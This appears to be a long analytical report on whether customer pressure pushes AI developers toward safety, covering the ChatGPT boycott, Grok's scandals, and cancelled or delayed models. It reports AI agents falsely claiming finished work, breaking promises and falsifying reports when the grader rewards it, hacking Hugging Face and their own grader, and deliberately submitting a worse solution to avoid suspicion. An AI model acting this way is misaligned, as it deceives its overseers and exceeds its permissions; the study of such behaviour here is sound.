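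Kennedy warned that beginners would not catch the flaws in Claude's code and would put serious defects into working products. Beginners who do complain are also less likely to help the developer, because they cannot say what went wrong. As more of Claude Code's customers come from outside programming, experts like Laurenzo will make up a smaller share of the users who might report problems.

Even experts notice less when an agent works unattended. Some Reddit users complained that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. InfoQ quoted one of them as saying that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation but "silent until 3 tasks downstream" in automated work.

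Logs can expose some kinds of dishonesty. If Claude Code reports that every test passed, and the log shows that it never ran the tests, a programmer can prove the report false. It is much harder to show from a log that the agent ignored one of twenty requirements or wrote a test too weak to fail. Laurenzo could count how many files Claude Code read before editing because the log recorded each one, but finding a missing requirement means comparing the finished work with the request, and many people use a coding agent to avoid that work.

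## Whether users left over scandals: the ChatGPT boycott and Grok

People who put up with an invented citation or a sloppy bug fix might still leave over something much worse. Many Americans deleted ChatGPT in February 2026, but because of a military contract rather than anything the chatbot had done. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages in July 2025 and made sexualized images of real people around the turn of 2026. Its downloads and revenue rose both times.

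### The contract behind the boycott

The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology. Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had made its own agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). Altman said the agreement included the same limits that Anthropic had demanded.

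Users accused Altman of opportunism, since he had earlier supported Anthropic's stand. A Reddit post urging people to "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" received 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Some people also objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated $25 million to a group supporting Trump. Altman later called the contract "opportunistic and sloppy," as Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports.

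The boycotters therefore objected to OpenAI's conduct, and making ChatGPT more accurate or less flattering would not have won them back. The boycott gave developers a reason to be careful about how they let governments use their models, which matters for safety, but it put no pressure on them to improve how their models behave.

### How many people left ChatGPT

Nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday, February 28, as on the day before, according to estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Over the first four days, uninstalls averaged three times their usual level. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold that Saturday. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store the same day, up from 124th a month earlier.

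Uninstalling an app is a weak way to leave a service, because it doesn't cancel a subscription or stop someone from using the website. Sensor Tower's percentages also don't measure what share of users left. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were then only 2% below the previous week, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend lull.

The protest lasted longer than a weekend. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT uninstalls peaked in the week of March 9–15, at about three times the average. Uninstalls were 413% higher than a year earlier in March and 132% higher in April, although ChatGPT also had more users to lose than in 2025. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to 5.

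Claude kept many of its new users. The table, based on monthly editions of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), shows each app's share of daily US users among seven chatbot apps.

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| February | 42% | about 4% | 15.3% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% | 13.5% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% | – |

ChatGPT's share fell 3.3 percentage points in March, about the same as in February, when the boycott had barely begun. Its share had been falling since at least August 2025, when it was 57%, and Apptopia found that Gemini had gained the most from that decline. Claude was also growing before the boycott, after Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. The boycott may have sped up Claude's growth considerably, but these figures show little additional loss for ChatGPT.

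Much of Claude's growth came from people who had not given up ChatGPT. According to Apptopia, the market's daily users grew by 5% from February to March. For every 100 daily users in the market in February, ChatGPT had 42 that month and about 41 in March, while Claude went from 4 to between 10 and 11. ChatGPT's net loss was only about a fifth of Claude's gain, though it could have lost more users and replaced some of them with new ones.

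Other evidence suggests that some people used ChatGPT less without leaving. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) compared how much time people spent in their original chatbot in the 30 days before and after they tried a second one. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude then spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. In the three other pairings, people spent more time in their original chatbot.

ChatGPT also kept growing worldwide despite the boycott, and its app passed one billion monthly users in May. But in the United States, its daily mobile users fell by 12% over the first five months of the year, according to Apptopia. Some users may have left over the contract, but the decline began before it.

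Claude gained these users during the same weeks that Anthropic's mistakes were making Claude Code worse. The chatbot and the coding assistant have partly different customers, so the new users may not have known about the faults. Still, a company's reputation for principle can attract people while one of its products is misbehaving more than usual.

### Whether one chatbot's growth comes from another's users

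A University of Maryland study offers one explanation for how Claude could grow so quickly without ChatGPT collapsing. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) compares the 30 days before each of 15 major launches with the 30 days after. It uses Sensor Tower's worldwide iPhone and Android data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, covering downloads, daily and monthly users, and money spent in the apps.

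Total daily users rose after every launch, by 13.7% on average. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, ChatGPT gained users too. Over the period, ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89% to about 79%, but its user count more than tripled, from 122 million to 392 million. Cohen and colleagues conclude that launches seem to enlarge the market instead of moving users from one assistant to another.

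The method can't establish that launches caused the growth. In a market expanding this fast, user numbers would have risen in most months anyway, and some of the 30-day windows overlapped. ChatGPT might also have grown faster if Claude's new model hadn't launched. A journal version of the study, *Three Winning AI Strategies*, says more cautiously that launches reward the launcher "without measurably harming rivals." The card data described earlier did show subscribers switching when a competitor released a stronger model, but the Maryland data mostly cover people who don't pay.

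The study ends two months before the boycott. Daniel McCarthy, one of its authors, later said in Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) that millions of people had moved toward Claude, yet OpenAI's number of active users was roughly flat because the dispute drew so much attention to AI assistants in general.

A simpler explanation is the difference in size. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If Claude's audience had doubled, and every newcomer had abandoned ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its users. A boycott can therefore greatly increase a small rival's audience while barely affecting the company it targets. Most who left probably paid OpenAI nothing, since Cohen and colleagues estimate that over 90% of ChatGPT's users never pay.

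### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok has its own app and website, but it also answers people publicly on Musk's social network, X. In July 2025 it posted many antisemitic replies there. This was a failure by the model itself, and far more serious than the faults users usually tolerate.

On July 9, xAI released its Grok 4 model. Within two days, daily revenue from Grok's iPhone app had risen by 325% to $419,000, according to MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns*. It then settled at around $310,000, about three times its level before the launch. Daily downloads rose from 52,000 to 197,000.

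The growth continued through the summer. Ariel (2025), in *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer*, estimates that Grok's app earned $2.6 million in June and $6.8 million in August, after app store fees. Over the same period, Gemini's mobile revenue grew by 55% and Claude's by 40%, while ChatGPT's fell by 8%.

The posts probably didn't cause this growth. Besides the new model, xAI had added animated characters and a video generator, and Musk was promoting them constantly. Some subscribers may have quit in disgust, but new ones more than replaced them, so falling sales can't have led xAI to rein in the posts.

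### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, X users began flooding Grok with requests to alter photos of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok made and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

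This was not minor misbehavior. In one sense Grok was obedient, because it did what these users asked, and the people harmed were those in the photos.

Demand for Grok jumped as the scandal spread. It rose from 44th place in Apple's app store the day after Christmas to fourth, as Sherwood News' *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* reports. Daily downloads roughly doubled, from about 500,000 in late December to almost a million in early January, according to Kantrowitz's *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026). The app earned $17 million after store fees in January, its best month up to then, according to Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year*.

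Grok had already been growing, so the images do not explain all of this growth. Its share of daily US users rose from 8% in September to 12% in December, about 1.3 percentage points a month, and then rose 3.2 points in January alone. News coverage may have attracted curious people as well as those who wanted to make such images.

Grok's use fell later. Worldwide downloads dropped from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, according to data from the tracking firm AppMagic reported by Social Media Today. Daily app users fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). Daily users in the United States fell a further 28% between April and June.

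Grok's US share held steady in February and fell only in March, well after xAI had restricted the image tools. If customers had been punishing xAI, the decline should have started in January, when the scandal was getting the most attention. Some people may have lost interest because Grok would no longer make the images they wanted. Competition is another likely cause, since Claude was growing quickly and more Grok users were also using rival chatbots.

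### Who made xAI change Grok

X at first answered journalists' questions with "legacy media lies," according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. The company then limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users, arguing that it could hold them accountable if they broke the law, but left the separate app and website largely untouched. Anyone who still wanted Grok to alter photos on X now had to buy a subscription, so the company could profit from the demand.

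On January 14, 2026, X announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also blocked users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal," according to a company statement quoted by DW.

Governments had been pressing the company for days. Europe and India had announced investigations, and the British prime minister had promised action. California announced an investigation the same day as X's new restrictions. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early 2026. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX later told investors it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, and that this had happened before.

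Three US senators urged Apple and Google in a letter to remove X and Grok from their app stores, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Apple later told senators that it had found X's changes largely sufficient but had rejected an update to the Grok app and privately warned that it might remove the app, according to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Apple accepted a later version after xAI made more changes.

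Apple's threat is the clearest case of outside pressure changing Grok, because Apple rejected one version and approved another. Apple could have cut Grok off from new iPhone customers by itself, while users would have had to leave in large numbers to do comparable damage. Apple had a small financial reason to keep Grok, because it takes a cut of App Store subscriptions. But it also had a reputation to protect, and senators were demanding that it act.

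It is unclear whether advertisers, another source of X's revenue, pressed for a change. They had only two or three weeks to do so between the first flood of requests and the January 14 restrictions.

### When the victims are not the customers

A woman whose photo a stranger had altered with Grok could complain to X, Apple or the police, but she might not have had a Grok subscription to cancel. She could close her X account if she had one, but that would not remove the image. The stranger who requested it might be a satisfied subscriber.

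Over six months, 82% of Grok's weekly users were men, compared with about half of ChatGPT's, according to figures Kantrowitz cites. Women, who appeared in most of the images known to the public, were therefore a small share of Grok's users. The figures don't show who made the images, and many male users surely had nothing to do with them.

Few of Grok's users paid for it. In March 2026, it had about 117 million monthly users, and 1.9 million people paid for its SuperGrok plans, according to Social Media Today. Another 4.4 million paid for X's premium plans, which include Grok among other benefits. If xAI had judged the image tool only by subscription revenue, it would have counted the money from people who enjoyed the tool but ignored the people it harmed.

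The boycott shows that customers sometimes act on behalf of others, because most people who deleted ChatGPT were not worried that the military would use it against them. The table compares the boycott with Grok's two scandals.

| | ChatGPT boycott | Grok's antisemitic posts | Grok's sexualized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | A company's military contract | The model's own statements | Images the model made for users |
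| People harmed or at risk | Possible targets of surveillance or weapons | Jewish people, including non-users | Women and children in the photos |
| Visibility | Widely reported | Public on X | Public on X |
| Substitute | Claude, whose developer had refused the military's terms | Several rival chatbots | Several rival chatbots |
| Use of the product | More uninstalls for weeks, little visible effect on ChatGPT's existing decline | Revenue rose | Record revenue, then a decline after restrictions |

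Grok's users did not leave in greater numbers, even though its worst output was public and they could have switched to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Grok's critics had no single rival to rally around, whereas the dispute over ChatGPT gave its critics an unusually clear alternative in Claude. ChatGPT's critics could also follow guides for moving their accounts, and Claude had recently added a way to import a chatbot's saved memories.

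The two companies' customers probably also differ. ChatGPT's audience is so broad that almost any political decision by OpenAI will anger millions of users. People who strongly dislike Musk or want a cautious chatbot may never have used Grok, so they would have had nothing to cancel when it caused a scandal. Users who wanted sexualized images of real people could not replace Grok with a chatbot that refused to make them.

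## Whether customer pressure can be relied on for AI safety

The ChatGPT boycott and the Grok scandals suggest that customers sometimes act on behalf of other people, but not dependably. This matters more for safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from AI systems, because a dangerous system could do a lot of damage before its developer's sales fell. The worry about tolerance rests on three premises:

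1. Users tolerate minor misbehavior.
2. Developers invest in behavior only as far as failures cost them.
3. Work on everyday behavior also makes AI systems safer.

Users' tolerance leaves safety underfunded if three premises are true: users tolerate minor misbehavior, developers invest in alignment mainly because of customer pressure, and fixing everyday faults also improves safety. Users clearly tolerate many faults, especially ones they enjoy or don't notice. The other two premises are more doubtful. If developers have other reasons to invest, tolerance does less damage. If fixing everyday faults does nothing for safety, tolerance hardly affects safety, but less tolerant customers wouldn't improve it either.

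### Whether unsafe models would sell

Optimists argue that unsafe AI will not sell. A bank won't let an agent manage its accounts if the agent might break the law or delete records, and the more work customers hand over, the more they will pay for reliability. On this view, how well a company's models are aligned could become the main limit on how widely it can sell them, so even a company that cared only about winning would invest heavily in alignment. Optimists also expect public alarm to grow as AI becomes more powerful. In early 2020 most governments gave COVID little attention, but within weeks many had imposed lockdowns. A similar reaction to AI could prevent companies from releasing a model without convincing evidence that it was safe.

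The usual objection to relying on customer pressure is that buyers reward systems that appear to do what they want. A bank will find out if an agent deletes its records, but not whether the agent would behave differently if nobody were monitoring it. Sales therefore fund work to prevent embarrassing failures in current products much more than research on whether future models will deceive their developers, which is also the research most likely to lack funding.

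Each side has a point about a different kind of failure. Customer pressure should work fairly well against dangerous faults that appear early and often and harm the customer, but badly against faults that stay hidden until a model is powerful enough to do great harm. If public alarm leads a government to stop a release, the pressure has come from the government, not from customers. The COVID comparison is also less comforting than it sounds, because governments acted only after the virus had spread.

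### The model OpenAI decided not to release

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article, that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

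Users often tolerate false reports of finished work. In the earlier study of AI agents, such reports did not stand out as a reason to stop delegating. No customer had used GPT-6.1 Astra, so none had complained about it or canceled because of it. OpenAI still did not release the model, which suggests that developers do not respond only to customers they have already lost.

OpenAI may still have been thinking about customers it expected to lose. Bypassing security controls was the one failure that clearly made people in that study less willing to delegate, and using unsafe tools without permission is a similar failure. The premise about costs is therefore more plausible if it includes losses a company foresees.

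OpenAI also gave up less by canceling the release than it might have, because it had plenty of other new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Jain compared the canceled model with its predecessor, so outsiders don't know how much deception OpenAI would accept in a model that was no worse than the last one.

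OpenAI had another reason for caution after a large group of its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. The company then stopped training new models for two weeks while it added monitoring and isolated its test environments. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes alignment tests that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. Customers cannot apply that kind of pressure, because the danger arises before they have a product to cancel.

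### Anthropic's delayed training run

Fear of losing customers explains Anthropic's delay even less well. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

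Customers could not have punished Anthropic over a model that did not exist, and its current models stayed on sale. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the six-week delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

A six-week delay to its next model might cost Anthropic roughly $780 million. This assumes the model would raise revenue by a tenth, and that revenue would otherwise continue at the third quarter's rate of $17.0 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival in the meantime and stayed there, and smaller if Anthropic made up some of the time later.

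The delay may serve Anthropic's interests in other ways. Better security protects its most valuable property from theft. Amodei (2026) announces the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also asks for legislation and offers Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration that the company believes in its own proposals. A company asking for limits on its whole industry is more persuasive if it has already accepted some itself.

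### What else makes developers careful

Costs other than lost customers can give a company reason to fix a fault that customers tolerate. In the earlier subscription example, such a fault cost the company $1.8 million in lost subscribers, too little to justify a $5 million repair. If the company also expected to lose $4 million through lawsuits, fines and trouble hiring, the total would be $5.8 million, and it would make the repair.

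Amodei thinks reputation among job applicants strongly influences AI companies. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top," in which market-like forces push rivals to match each other's good conduct. He adds that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect, a modest claim given that he has good reason to present safety as a selling point.

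In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but doubts that it is enough. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't care much about, which would mislead rivals about its importance. He also objects that Anthropic leads by example while racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages others to race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

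Business customers can press developers harder than individuals can, but they have little reason to pay for protecting anyone else. A company that was happy with OpenAI's agents would have lost nothing when other agents attacked Hugging Face.

Courts and regulators can act for people who aren't customers. Lawsuits may have hastened the retirement of GPT-4o, and xAI restricted Grok's image tools while governments were investigating. But courts and regulators are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

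That leaves conviction, which is hard to separate from good public relations. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't. Conviction probably mattered in the November delay, since nothing outside the company required the delay. But conviction depends on who runs a company and how far behind its rivals it is. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

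The autumn's decisions therefore count against the claim that developers invest in their models' behavior only when customers punish them, but they don't show that developers' other motives are dependable. Both decisions were voluntary, both companies had other products to sell, and the industry had just had a serious scare. Outsiders also hear when a company announces that it is holding back a model, but seldom hear about internal warnings that a company overruled.

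### Whether training for good behavior produces it

GPT-6.1 Astra offers some support for the premise that fixing everyday faults also improves safety. An agent that falsely reports running a test wastes a programmer's time, and a more capable agent with the same fault could conceal an attack. Testing whether agents report their work honestly can help catch both problems.

Removing the fault is harder than catching it. In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores a model's answers is often a program, such as one that checks whether code passes its tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such training teaches reward-seeking, which means doing what the model believes the grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. Good behavior can hide reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking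 model tells the truth whenever the grader rewards truth, just as an honest model does.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, got around this by changing models' beliefs about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. If each copy then shifts toward the behavior its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader.

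The method was applied to unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, and was then given a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
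| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read the documents, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that they corrupted the model. Its behavior changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It could therefore keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

The result was similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and the law, although the increase was uncertain on some tests.

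Customers could not buy these versions, so the results are weak evidence of how often the released o3 breaks promises. They do show that training for capability can create a tendency that safety training has to remove. Højmark and colleagues think it may be hard to remove, because a model can respond to safety training by learning which behavior earns a reward in each setting. It would then do well on safety tests without being safe elsewhere.

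The study used an automated grader, but users' approval can also serve as the grade, as it did when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up clicks. Customers who pay for finished work and rarely check how the agent did it reward something close to "finish at all costs." Checking lets customers reward honesty, at least in work they are able to check.

### Whether fixing visible faults hides the rest

Everyday faults, such as cheating on a programming exercise, may be a sign of a broader problem. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. When it chose between coding styles, a task unrelated to cheating, it shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15 in another model, Kimi K2.5.

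Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluation group METR recorded more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested in the same setup. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei writes that the agents tried to hack the program grading them during that attack. Anyone who had dismissed the earlier cheating as a nuisance would have missed an important warning sign, although this is a single case and an unreleased model also played a key part in the attack.

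The warning is useful only if the developer fixes the cause. Suppose an agent files 100 false reports per 1,000 jobs, 60 on work that users check and 40 on work that nobody checks. The table compares two fixes.

| | False reports users catch | False reports nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 60 | 40 |
| The agent becomes more honest | 6 | 4 |
| The agent learns which work users check | 6 | 40 |

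Customers see the same improvement from either repair and would pay the same for it. If the second repair is cheaper, a company guided by customer satisfaction will choose it, perhaps without realizing it. The visible faults also stop being a good warning. At first, visible false reports outnumbered hidden ones, but now there are six visible and 40 hidden.

Less tolerant customers wouldn't solve this, because they would make both repairs more profitable by the same amount. The developer would still have no commercial reason to prefer the honest one. Models can already behave in ways that hide a fault. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

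Fixing minor faults helps make AI safer when developers use the faults to find out what is wrong with their training, but not when they only train the model until people stop complaining.

### Competition between misaligned providers

Competition might protect users even if no developer can build a fully aligned model, as long as their models are misaligned in different ways. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor choosing among AI advisers, each sponsored by a drug company. Each adviser's goal combines helping patients with favoring its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, the biases cancel out, and the average of the advisers' goals is the doctor's own goal.

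In their model, u is how much the user values an outcome, and U₁, U₂ and so on are how much each provider values it. The main condition is that some mixture of the providers' values comes close to the user's:

u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c,

where the weights w cannot be negative and c is a constant. No single provider has to share the user's goals.

Suppose a user cares equally about accurate advice and an engaging conversation. Provider A gives accuracy 80% of the weight and engagement 20%, and provider B does the reverse. Both currently offer advice that scores 6 out of 10 on both qualities. Either could switch to a style that scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for engagement.

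| | Weight on accuracy / engagement | Value of current style | Value of accurate style |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 50/50 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Provider A | 80/20 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Provider B | 20/80 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Provider C | 30/70 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The user's weights are the average of A's and B's, so any change that helps the user must also help at least one of them. Here the accurate style helps A, so A offers it and the user chooses A. Collina and colleagues prove more generally that when the condition holds and a user picks the best provider after a trial period, the user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned provider. They prove similar results for a user who consults every provider, under extra assumptions about what the user can learn from the conversations.

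If C replaces A in the market, both providers lean toward engagement, and no mixture of their goals weighs accuracy as heavily as the user does. The accurate style would still be better for the user, but neither provider offers it because both prefer things as they are. The number of providers matters less than whether some of them lean toward accuracy.

The researchers found that the condition is often plausible for matters of opinion. In real survey data, a mixture of language models' answers matched people's opinions better than any single model did. Flattery may be different, because all 54 additional models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favored the user's side, and developers who use similar training methods and compete for users' approval may well produce the same faults.

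The model is too pessimistic in one way, because its providers care only about what the user ends up doing. Real companies also earn money by winning customers, so even C might offer accurate advice if that brought in enough subscribers. It is also too optimistic, because its user knows how each provider's system behaves. Real users often can't tell which provider is more accurate, and a trial period won't reveal a fault that appears only when nobody is checking.

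*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users with different goals. It compares providers that can tailor their systems to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same one. Under a version of the same condition, tailoring gives every user nearly what an aligned provider could give them using the information that all the providers share. Without tailoring, all users can end up with almost useless advice, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to stop some users from acting on it in ways the provider dislikes.

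Neither paper shows that competition makes AI safe for people other than its users. A chatbot that serves its user's goals well does harm when the user wants a sexualized image of a stranger. The papers' models leave out the people in Grok's images unless they are also users, and even then the theorems guarantee only that their own chatbot will serve them well, which doesn't protect them from other people's chatbots.

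### What could supplement customers

Published behavior tests could help customers choose between systems whose honesty they can't judge for themselves. For example, a developer might report how often its agent falsely claims to have done work. Zou's privacy survey suggests that some customers might pay more for a better score. But developers might train models to do well on the published test. Højmark and colleagues saw some models identify the researchers' scenarios as tests and choose what they inferred the testers wanted. Independent testers would therefore need to keep some tasks secret and replace them often.

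Telling users about model changes takes less effort and should be less controversial. With a dated list of changes, users would have known where to look during Claude Code's decline, and their complaints would have been more useful to Anthropic. Such a list would not help with faults that users never notice.

Incident reporting would reveal some of the harm that customers never hear about. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei argued that every leading developer should act as though the attack had happened to it, and said that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Prompt reports would let other companies check for the same problem. But companies can only report incidents they notice, and OpenAI took a week to discover the attack. A rule that required reporting but not monitoring could even discourage companies from looking for incidents.

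Outside auditors could find faults that neither customers nor published scores reveal, if developers gave them enough access. Højmark and colleagues had to retrain unfinished versions of o3, which no customer could have done. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and says the work has begun. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can later withdraw their access, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

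Liability makes developers pay for harm whether or not their customers object. In the laboratory market for credence goods, it improved sellers' behavior when reputation and competition did not. Courts are less reliable than a laboratory rule, since victims may not know that an AI system harmed them or may lose too little to sue. Liability also weakens for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If an accident has probability p and would cause damage D, and the company could pay at most W, its expected liability is at most

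p × min(D, W).

Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the expected liability is only $100 million. A $300 million safeguard that removes the risk would be worth having, but the threat of lawsuits would not persuade the company to buy it.

Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough. Amodei's outline for a law consists of risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower frontier development. Complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits, and states could set stricter rules in most areas.

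His proposals deserve some suspicion, because a large company that already follows a rule may gain when smaller rivals have to follow it too. Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking this advantage, as he acknowledges. But some of the proposals would also restrict Anthropic itself, and a law can require a careless company to stop before it trains its next model. Customers can't do that by rewarding careful companies after they release a product.
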